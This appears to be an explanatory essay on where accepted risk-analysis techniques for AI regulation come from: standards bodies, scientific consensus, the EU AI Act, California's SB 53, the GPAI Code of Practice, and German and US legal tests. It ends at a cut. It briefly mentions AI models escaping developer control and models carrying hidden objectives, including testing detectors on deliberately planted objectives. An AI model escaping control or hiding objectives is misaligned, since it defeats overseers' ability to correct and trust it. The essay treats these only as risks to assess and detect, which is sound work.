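# Standards Bodies and Scientific Consensus as Sources of Accepted Risk-Analysis Techniques for AI Regulation

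## Why AI laws require risk analysis without naming a technique

Risk analysis means identifying how a system could cause harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Engineers have long done it for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power stations, and recent laws require companies to do it for artificial intelligence. Two prominent examples, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, do not specify which method companies must use.

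A company still needs a specific, repeatable way to do the analysis, and it needs to know that a regulator or court will consider it adequate. Regulators look for such techniques in the technical standards that standards bodies publish and in agreement among scientists. What either source would have to supply depends on what the laws leave unspecified.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

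Boiling water in a kettle is a hazard. A toddler playing within reach of the cord creates a hazardous situation. If the child pulls the kettle over, that is a hazardous event, and the scald is the harm. The same hazard poses much less risk in an office that children never enter, because the probability of harm depends on who is exposed, how often the event happens and whether anyone can avoid or limit the injury.

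Risk identification is the search for hazards and the ways they could lead to harm. Risk estimation assigns a probability and a severity to each. Together, these two steps make up risk analysis. Risk evaluation then compares the estimate with the tolerable level of risk. Risk assessment consists of both analysis and evaluation.

People use "risk" and "risk analysis" in different ways, which causes confusion when lawyers, engineers and AI researchers work on the same document. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, compiled its *Risk Lexicon* (2021) because several definitions were in circulation, and its definition of "risk analysis" can also include managing and communicating risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk much more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on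 an organisation's objectives, including opportunities.

The EU legislature followed product-safety usage when it defined risk in *Article 3* of the AI Act, and the definition matches Guide 51 almost word for word. But harm in Guide 51 is physical or material, whereas the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women, for example, injures nobody and damages no property. The 68 definitions in the original Act do not include "harm" or "hazard". Product regulators already have a scale for injuries, since OPSS cites EU guidelines with four categories of severity, from harm that first aid can treat to death. An analyst who wants to grade the severity of discrimination has to find a scale outside the Act's definitions.

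### Process, technique and criterion

A rule about risk can specify the steps a company must follow (the process), how it analyzes the risk (the technique), or how much risk is tolerable (the acceptability criterion). People often confuse these, and a rule that specifies one may seem to specify all three.

Take the kettle again. A process rule might tell the manufacturer to list the hazards, estimate each risk, reduce the large ones and keep a record. The manufacturer could obey every word and still not know how to arrive at an estimate. For that it needs a technique, such as a fault tree: a diagram that starts from the harm and works backwards through the events that must combine to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cord hangs within a child's reach on one day in 10, that the child pulls it on one such day in 10,000, and that the water is scalding one twentieth of the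 time. Multiplying gives

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 per home per day,

or about one scald a year for every 5,500 homes.

The multiplication assumes that the child is no likelier to pull the cord when the water is hot. But a kettle that has just boiled is steaming, noisy and in use, so a pull may be more likely then. If half of all pulls happen while the water is scalding, the last figure rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the answer becomes one scald a year for every 550 homes. If the criterion is no more than one scald a year per 1,000 homes, the kettle passes under the first calculation but fails under the second, although the process and the criterion are the same in both. A law that doesn't specify the technique therefore leaves the verdict partly open.

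No calculation can determine the criterion for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society". The mature field of medical devices separates the risk-management process, the criterion and the choice of technique. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard also known as ISO 14971, sets out a detailed process and requires each manufacturer to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It also allows other standards or regulations to require particular methods. Guidance on choosing among techniques is in a separate document, IEC 31010.

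### What three legal duties leave open

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must maintain a risk management system throughout the product's life. It has to:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
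- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks as data arrive from systems already on the market;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

Article 9 requires a process, and it comes closest to specifying a technique in its rule on testing. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the article gives no further guidance on choosing them. The provider of a recruitment tool might measure the difference in wrongful rejections between men and women and set the threshold at two percentage points. Another provider might choose a different metric and a looser threshold.

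The criterion for acceptable risk is just as open. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges or by what standard. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's draft was unworkable in requiring "any" remaining risk to be judged acceptable, and called for cost–benefit considerations and guidance from regulators. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase using an older principle of safety law, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That reading has to be reconciled with Article 9's requirement that providers eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", since a measure can be feasible without being worth its cost.

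Companies have more time to settle such questions because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which deferred the dates for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* give the legislature's reasons for the amendment and cover this deferral.

Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, which are general-purpose AI models capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties for models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*, their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", where "state of the art" is a legal standard of quality. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

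Testing a model and estimating its risk are separate tasks. A test can establish that a model answers most expert questions about dangerous pathogens. To turn that result into a risk estimate, someone has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much more it would help them than a textbook would, and how many victims there might be. Article 55 provides no method for this step. It also doesn't mention an acceptable level of remaining risk, so it provides less guidance than Article 9 on that criterion as well.

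SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers developers of frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

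The California legislature put numbers on severity but not on probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

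### Why legislators leave the technique open

The committee's analysis quotes the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, which found that AI laboratories have the most complete information about what their models can do and what risks they pose. A legislature that named a technique would therefore be choosing it for systems it cannot inspect.

Legislation is also slow. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, dates the first full draft to April 2021 and the final text to June 2024. In between, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalls, GPT-4 passed the bar exam, though language models had struggled to produce sentences a few years earlier. Any technique named in the 2021 draft would have been meant for the systems of 2021. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of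 SB 53, he similarly argued that a framework for AI must "keep pace with the technology itself".

Both arguments justify delegating the choice of technique much more than they justify delegating the criterion for acceptable risk. Engineers may know better than elected representatives whether a fault tree suits a given system, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a society should tolerate in return for a useful product. ISO acknowledge that patients, doctors, manufacturers and governments may each value the same risk differently. OPSS define risk evaluation as the point where policy considerations, including public and political concerns, are added to the technical result. Because Article 9 leaves "acceptable" undefined, whoever fills the gap decides a political question as well as a technical one.

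Expertise and speed only partly explain California's approach, too. SB 1047 would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. SB 53 has no such board, and its sponsors responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits and the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. California largely left the technical detail to developers, whereas the EU legislature handed it to other institutions.

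### What companies and regulators lose

When a law names no technique, a company can spend heavily on an analysis and learn only during an investigation that the regulator considers the method inadequate. The European Commission presents harmonised standards, which are European standards written at its request to support EU law, as a remedy. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, and the authorities then have to prove that it does not comply. Without a standard, the burden of proof stays with the company. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. A careful company is also at a commercial disadvantage, because a competitor with a cheaper and weaker method can claim to have met the same duty.

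When a law doesn't name a technique, a regulator loses the ability to compare developers' results. If one developer asks a panel of specialists how much its model would help a weapon-maker, and another measures how novices perform with and without the model, their results may differ even if the models are identical. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers' published safety summaries already vary so widely in depth that they can make some models look safer than others when they are not.

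Leaving the technique unnamed also makes the law harder to enforce, because a developer that honestly describes a weak technique and then follows it appears to have met SB 53's core duty to publish a framework and comply with it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This may be too pessimistic, since the law also requires developers to report serious incidents, but those reports come after something has gone wrong and can't replace checking the analysis beforehand.

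### Standards bodies and scientific consensus

Standards bodies are the first place to look for a risk-analysis technique. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies that writes standards for most fields of industry. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, brings together Europe's national standards bodies, and CENELEC does the same for electrotechnical standards. Since 2021, CEN and CENELEC have run a joint committee, JTC 21, that drafts standards for the AI Act. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also belongs on the list, although it is a government agency and issues its AI Risk Management Framework itself, as voluntary guidance.

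The second source is scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among qualified researchers based on published and tested evidence. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both "scientific literature" and "widely accepted national and international standards" when it advises each year on whether to update the law's definitions.

A standards committee can agree on a procedure that nobody has tested, and a finding that researchers accept may not yet have been turned into a procedure a company could follow. Neither kind of agreement is far advanced for AI. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available methods and found that many remain theoretical or tied to one domain, without broad testing in real organisations. Ziosi and colleagues report a "lack of stable scientific consensus"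 on the most advanced systems and attribute it to the pace of technological change, which also discouraged legislators from naming a technique.

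## What counts as an accepted technique

An accepted technique is one that a regulator or court will treat as adequate without requiring a new argument for it. A company that uses one must still apply it competently, and the authority may still find the resulting risk too high. The kettle manufacturer, for instance, would have to justify its estimate that the cord dangles one day in 10, but not its use of a fault tree.

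That is acceptance by a legal authority. Practitioners, by contrast, accept a technique when they use it routinely, and scientists accept it when published tests have persuaded them that its results match reality well enough for the purpose. A technique can have one kind of acceptance without the others. Astrologers broadly agree on how to cast a horoscope, though tests do not support the results, and a statistical method can pass every test for a decade before any company adopts it. The law therefore has to specify whose acceptance counts, and legal systems differ on this.

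### Three grades in German law

German law has an explicit scale, which grew out of a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", but the state's administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and compared three formulas that a legislature can use to keep a law up to date with technical progress.

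A law can refer to the *generally recognised rules of technology*. Agencies and courts then only have to find out what most practising technicians think. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety in standards, describes such rules as solutions "tried and tested in the field". The rules are easy to identify but lag behind new technology.

If the law refers to the *state of the art* instead, a technique can qualify without being generally recognized or confirmed in practice, even if most firms still use an older one. The judges acknowledged that this standard makes it harder for agencies and courts to establish and assess the facts.

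The Atomic Energy Act goes further and refers to the *state of science and technology*. According to the full German judgment, the operator must take whatever precaution the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, and if engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

The judges accepted that undefined terms make the law less certain, because agencies and courts have to decide what they mean. But they held that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". They also allowed the executive to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, as long as the probability of an accident is lower when the possible harm is more serious.

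Even under the strictest formula, the licensing authority decides which researchers to believe when they disagree. In its 1985 ruling on a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that courts may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a plaintiff's brief about another nuclear plant, quotes a 2008 decision that restates this rule.

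### Expert evidence and industry custom in American courts

American courts have faced a similar problem with expert witnesses. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear the results of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington refused because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field, which the judges took to be physiology and psychology. A judge who applies this test only has to find out what the relevant scientists think of a method, without assessing the science. But the choice of field can determine the answer, since professional lie-detector examiners would probably have been more favourable than psychologists.

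The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. The Court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
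- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards that control how people apply it;
- whether it has general acceptance among the relevant scientists.

General acceptance thus became one piece of evidence among several. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that judges would have to become amateur scientists. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts. It also noted that acceptance within a field shows little if the field itself is unreliable, as with astrology.

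The older test still matters for AI because California's courts, where the Attorney General would enforce SB 53, require general acceptance for new scientific techniques. A federal judge could therefore admit testimony based on a new way of analyzing a frontier model, even if a California judge would exclude it.

*Frye* and *Daubert* concern what evidence a court may hear. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court addressed a separate question, whether a company had taken enough care. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug companies did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device,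 so courts must decide how much care is required. An AI company that defends its risk analysis by pointing out that its rivals do the same is relying on the argument Hand rejected.

### Two meanings of "state of the art" in EU rules

The EU AI Act uses the phrase "state of the art" without defining it. The phrase is the middle grade on the German scale, but some of those who have since interpreted it for AI have set a lower standard and others a higher one.

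For high-risk systems, the Act calls for generally acknowledged state-of-the-art methods. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act leaves the technical experts who write standards to work out what those methods are. Clause 3.2.7 of their draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The committee took this wording from an older ISO/IEC guide and added a note that the state of the art is "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology", which does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental. The note brings the definition close to the lowest German grade, the majority opinion of technicians.

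The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, defines the state of the art for models with systemic risk as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The forefront of research is much closer to the strictest German grade, and it includes some of the work that CEN-CENELEC allow companies to ignore.

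Suppose a company trains a model with systemic risk and also sells a recruitment tool built on it. Under the draft standard, the company could analyse the tool with methods the industry has used for years, but for the model itself, the Code would have it look for the most advanced methods that research supports.

The European Commission's official web page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the Safety and Security chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but the chapter is less concrete about risk analysis. Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art and gives examples, such as adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (methods for tracing how a model could lead to harm) but names none.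 Measure 3.4 sets the same standard for estimating probability and severity.

Appendix 3 of the Code adds quality requirements for model evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) summarises them as requiring evaluations to target specific systemic risks, display high scientific and technical rigour, and match the context in which people are expected to use the model. The Code's glossary defines rigour as internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility. The glossary applies this definition only to evaluations and has no comparable account of rigour for risk modelling.

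The Code also requires providers to keep a justification for each best practice or state-of-the-art method they use, and to show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A technique that each provider must justify separately is not yet an accepted one, so the Code requires advanced methods without guaranteeing that any particular method will be accepted.

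*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* observes that, for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy, the Act relies partly on the state of the art in mitigation. How much harm the law tolerates may therefore also depend on how accepted techniques are defined.

### Three difficult cases

The risk matrix, one of the most widely used techniques, shows how these tests differ. It is a grid with probability on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

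Take an invented matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at a probability of 50% and at damage of €50 million. A risk below both lines is low, a risk above both is high, and anything else is medium. A 45% chance of €45 million in damage is then low, while a 60% chance of €10 million is medium. But the expected damage is

0.45 × €45 million = €20.25 million for the "low" risk, and

0.60 × €10 million = €6 million for the "medium" one.

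The matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. A 51% chance of losing €1 million and a 99% chance of losing €49 million both count as medium, although the expected damage of the second is about 95 times as large. Cox showed that the errors are worst when more likely harms are less severe, and that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. AI risks plausibly follow this pattern, since everyday mistakes are common and mostly mild, while a catastrophe would be rare and severe.

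The matrix would nevertheless pass as a generally recognised rule of technology, because most practitioners are content with it. Its status under the draft European standard is unclear, because it is generally accepted as good practice, but "consolidated findings of science" ought to include a mathematical proof. The Code lists the matrix as an adequate format for expressing risk estimates, and the same measure requires state-of-the-art estimation methods. A provider can satisfy both provisions by estimating the probabilities and damages properly and using the matrix only to present them. Cox's objection applies when the matrix is used to rank the risks. A judge who followed *The T.J. Hooper* might also expect a company that has the two numbers to multiply them, since this would cost even less than the radio receivers in that case.

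Now suppose a university group publishes a new technique for estimating how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Two other groups reproduce the results, but no company uses it. The technique can't be a generally recognised rule, because practitioners have no experience of it. A company that follows the draft standard may use it but need not. It could qualify as state of the art, the middle German grade, because that grade does not depend on general recognition. A judge applying *Frye* would ask whether the wider field had accepted it, whereas one applying *Daubert* would give weight to the tests, the publications and any measured error rate.

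Under the Code, the new technique is arguably at the forefront of research, so every signatory would have to use something at least as good. It is unclear whether this duty would begin with the technique's first publication, with its second reproduction, or when the AI Office announces it. A provider that finished its evaluations a week before one of these events needs to know which one triggers the duty.

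Conversely, a test that every leading laboratory runs but no outsider has reproduced is almost by definition best practice under the Code, because only acceptance among providers counts. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone, and notes that this chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. A few companies with a shared interest in low compliance costs could therefore decide among themselves what counts as best practice.

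Use by several laboratories would not make an unpublished test state of the art. The Code's reproducibility requirement offers some protection, since a provider can meet it through peer review or reproduction by third parties. But the provider can also meet it by securely releasing enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office, so a test may satisfy the Code before anyone outside the company has run it. Under *Frye*, the outcome would depend on whether the relevant field is the laboratories' own evaluators or the wider research community. Under *Daubert*, the lack of publication and of a known error rate would count against the test, however many laboratories used it.

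### Who determines the state of the art

In their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) try to resolve cases like these for the Code. They argue that scientific discourse among a wider community of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, determines the state of the art, rather than providers' practice alone. Marta Ziosi, one of the 17 authors, was also a vice-chair of a working group named on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the memo has some authority on what the drafters intended, though it would not bind a court.

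Under the Code's glossary, best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that helped write the memo, concludes in a summary with the same title that the basis of validation must therefore move from providers to the "broader expert ecosystem".

This conclusion doesn't strictly follow. "Beyond best practice" could describe how good a technique is, regardless of who has checked it. If a laboratory secretly developed a better technique than its rivals had, that technique could, read literally, be at the forefront of technology. The better argument for the memo's interpretation is that if providers could validate their own claims to be at the forefront, they would control the state of the art just as they control best practice, and the Code's distinction between the two would achieve little.

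On this view anyone can advance the state of the art, as long as the evidence is robust. The Future Society gives peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation (the structured collection of expert judgements) as examples of validation, but these establish different things. Peer reviewers judge whether a method is sensible, usually without running it. Reproduction shows that other people get the same result, which may still be wrong. Anyone who repeats the first kettle calculation, for example, will repeat its mistake. Elicitation shows what experts believe, so asking more experts doesn't test a technique that consists of asking experts for estimates.

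#### The three criteria

Eder and colleagues propose that a measure should be available, proportionate and verifiable before it counts as state of the art, and they draw these criteria from precedents in EU law.

Availability means that providers can feasibly adopt the measure. This makes the memo's standard less strict than the German "state of science and technology" standard, under which a necessary precaution that nobody can yet build is a reason to refuse the licence. If every available technique for estimating a risk is poor, the best of them can still be state of the art. To guard against this, the Code separately requires providers to add a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, but to choose a sensible margin they need some idea of how wrong the estimate could be.

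Proportionality means that a measure should be at what The Future Society calls "the optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". A technique is on this frontier if no alternative is both more effective and less burdensome. For example, if testers plant 100 dangerous behaviours in a model, technique A might find 60 of them in 100 hours, technique B 80 in 1,000 hours, and technique C 70 in 1,200 hours. C is off the frontier because B finds more behaviours in less time. A and B are both on it, so choosing between them requires deciding whether finding 20 more behaviours is worth 900 more hours.

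According to the memo, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures where risks are uncertain or elevated. The risks from the most advanced models are nearly always uncertain or elevated, so the principle will usually favour B. Providers can limit the cost by working in stages, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* notes that the Code already makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of lighter ones. A more serious problem is that figures like those for A, B and C seldom exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the research, found only limited evidence on how well AI risk-management practices work in the real world. Until there is more evidence, claims that a technique is on the frontier will rest largely on judgement.

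Verifiability means independent experts can scrutinise the claims made for a measure, with documented methods and reproducible test results. Verifiability can conflict with the memo's account of availability, which allows partial disclosure where full publication would be dangerous or make a method less effective. Outsiders can't fully check a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens if its questions are secret, although vetted experts could do so on the public's behalf.

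Some claims may also be impossible for any outsider to verify. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, examines 21 AI governance instruments and distinguishes the kinds of claim they require. People who can run a model and read its documentation can check how robust it is against specified inputs or how it scores on measures of bias. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit calls for this sort of evidence, which third parties can reproduce. But with current methods, the same access isn't enough to verify that a model has no hidden objectives.

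If applied strictly, the verifiability criterion could therefore mean that no technique counts as state of the art for some of the gravest risks. It is less restrictive if it applies to claims about the technique rather than claims about the model. For example, researchers can train a hidden objective into a test model and measure how often a technique finds it. Others can repeat that experiment, and the result is informative even though it can't prove that a commercial model has no hidden objectives.

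#### When experts disagree

The memo's process for updating the state of the art has three steps. First, monitoring identifies gaps in current practice, such as when a new risk emerges. Next, anyone with a technique that might fill a gap develops it and submits evidence. The AI Office then assesses whether the technique meets the criteria and announces the result. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts established under the AI Act, supports the Office where necessary. To support this process, the memo recommends official guidance on measuring effectiveness, secure channels for submitting evidence, a formal role for the Panel in contested cases and regular use of existing expert networks. It also recommends a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

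This process is in tension with the claim that the expert community determines the state of the art, because experts would supply the techniques and evidence but the AI Office would decide. Someone has to decide, because peer review and reproduction don't settle every dispute. For example, two sound studies might reach opposite conclusions about whether a laboratory exercise predicts what real attackers could do with a model. A judge applying *Frye* would look for the prevailing opinion in the field, while a judge applying *Daubert* would weigh the methods. The memo leaves the decision to an agency with scientific advisers, as German nuclear law does.

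EU courts have given public authorities considerable discretion in such disputes. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court held that the EU institutions could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. By analogy, the AI Office could probably overrule the Scientific Panel, but it would need to give scientific reasons of its own.

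The register would do more than any other proposal to turn "state of the art" into acceptance in the legal sense. A provider could look up a technique and the date it was listed, which would settle when the university group's method became the benchmark. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, can now help communicate the state of the art to providers, but The Future Society expects a register to guide everyone else as well.

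A list comes close to the rigid rules that the Kalkar judges thought would hold back safety, and a provider may stop looking for better techniques once a listed one protects it. The AI Office would have to remove techniques as readily as it added them, which is hard once a technique is in general use. Companies still use risk matrices, for example, 18 years after Cox published his proofs.

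## How standards bodies reach consensus

Standards committees use "consensus" in a technical sense. ISO/IEC Guide 2, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. CEN and CENELEC have adopted this vocabulary as a European standard.

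Under the definition of consensus, an expert who objects once and then drops the matter has not sustained the opposition, and a complaint about the layout of a table does not concern a substantial issue. A lone statistician who proves that a formula is wrong may not count as an important part of the interests concerned. A committee must listen and negotiate, but nobody has to test the document or support an argument with evidence. The definition also doesn't specify how much opposition prevents consensus, so standards bodies add voting rules.

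### From work item to published standard

The harmonised standards for the AI Act come from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The two organisations have members in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. These national members nominate experts to the working groups that write the drafts, and later vote on the drafts.

The first AI Act standard to complete the process was prEN 18286 (the prefix marks a draft European standard). It specifies a quality management system, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the formal decision to start work on prEN 18286, known as approval of the "new work item", came in October 2024.

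During drafting, experts comment on a text and its editor proposes a response to each comment. Anyone who dislikes the response can file a request for reconsideration, which the working group then discusses. In late 2025 the same working group was reviewing more than 400 such requests on prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. It reached unanimous agreement on the quality-management draft on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews.

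The draft then went to public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. An enquiry combines a consultation with a vote in which only the national members take part. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as trade unions and equality bodies, that could also comment.

CEN uses a weighted vote with two tests for European standards. At least 55% of the voting members must be in favour, and their countries must hold at least 65% of the combined population of the countries voting. Abstentions do not count. If 18 of 30 voting members approve a draft, it passes the first test with 60%. But if those 18 countries have 270 million of the 450 million inhabitants, the draft fails the second test, because that is also only 60%.

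When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN's *Voting policy* applies "double counting" to members' votes at the work-item, enquiry and formal-vote stages. This is probably because a 2022 change in EU law reserves decisions on such standards for the national bodies of the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population of those countries, so together they can block any draft. Small countries can also block a draft if enough of them vote against it.

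prEN 18286 failed both tests, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February. More than 45% of the voting members must therefore have opposed it, which rules out a veto by a few large countries as the whole explanation. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

The editor prepared a response to every comment, and the committee scheduled a meeting in London and online for 2 to 6 March 2026 to examine requests for reconsideration. Over five eight-hour days, discussing all 1,288 comments would have left less than two minutes for each. The procedure avoids this by requiring dissatisfied commenters to object a second time before the group discusses their point. In practice, people therefore sustain their opposition by objecting again, which is easier for those whose employers pay for their time.

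A revised text normally goes to a formal vote, in which members accept or reject it as it stands. The vote on EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, closed on 11 June 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) in the iTeh Standards catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the standard passed, and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) shows that it was published as EN 18286:2026 by 30 July. National members must now make it a national standard without altering it. A standard gains its legal effect when it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker, in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, dates to 14 October 2026 for EN 18286.

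### Publication without a formal vote

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, changed the rules for prEN 18286 before it reached the enquiry. At their meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025, they adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the last quarter of 2026. If members approve a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee will then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

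The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

ETUC reported that some of the working groups' experts raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. There are grounds for objecting under Guide 2. A committee that postpones comments until after publication has not tried to reconcile them with the text that companies will use. An expert who can only send final comments to a small drafting group also has less influence than one whose agreement the group needs.

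CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that every draft would still go through a full public enquiry. They also had a real problem to solve, since companies were approaching legal deadlines without standards to follow. But an enquiry protects dissenters less if the committee can defer their comments after a positive vote.

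The shortcut also changes how a national body should vote. Under the ordinary procedure, a delegation that liked most of a draft but wanted ten clauses changed could vote yes and attach comments, because the committee had to consider them before the formal vote. Under the new procedure, a yes vote could lead to the draft being published with all ten clauses unchanged, so voting no is safer. This may partly explain why a text that its working group unanimously supported in October met so much opposition by January, although the delegations may simply have disliked the content.

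prEN 18286 failed its enquiry, so it did not qualify for the shortcut to publication. If it had passed, it could have been published with none of the 1,288 comments resolved.

### Who takes part

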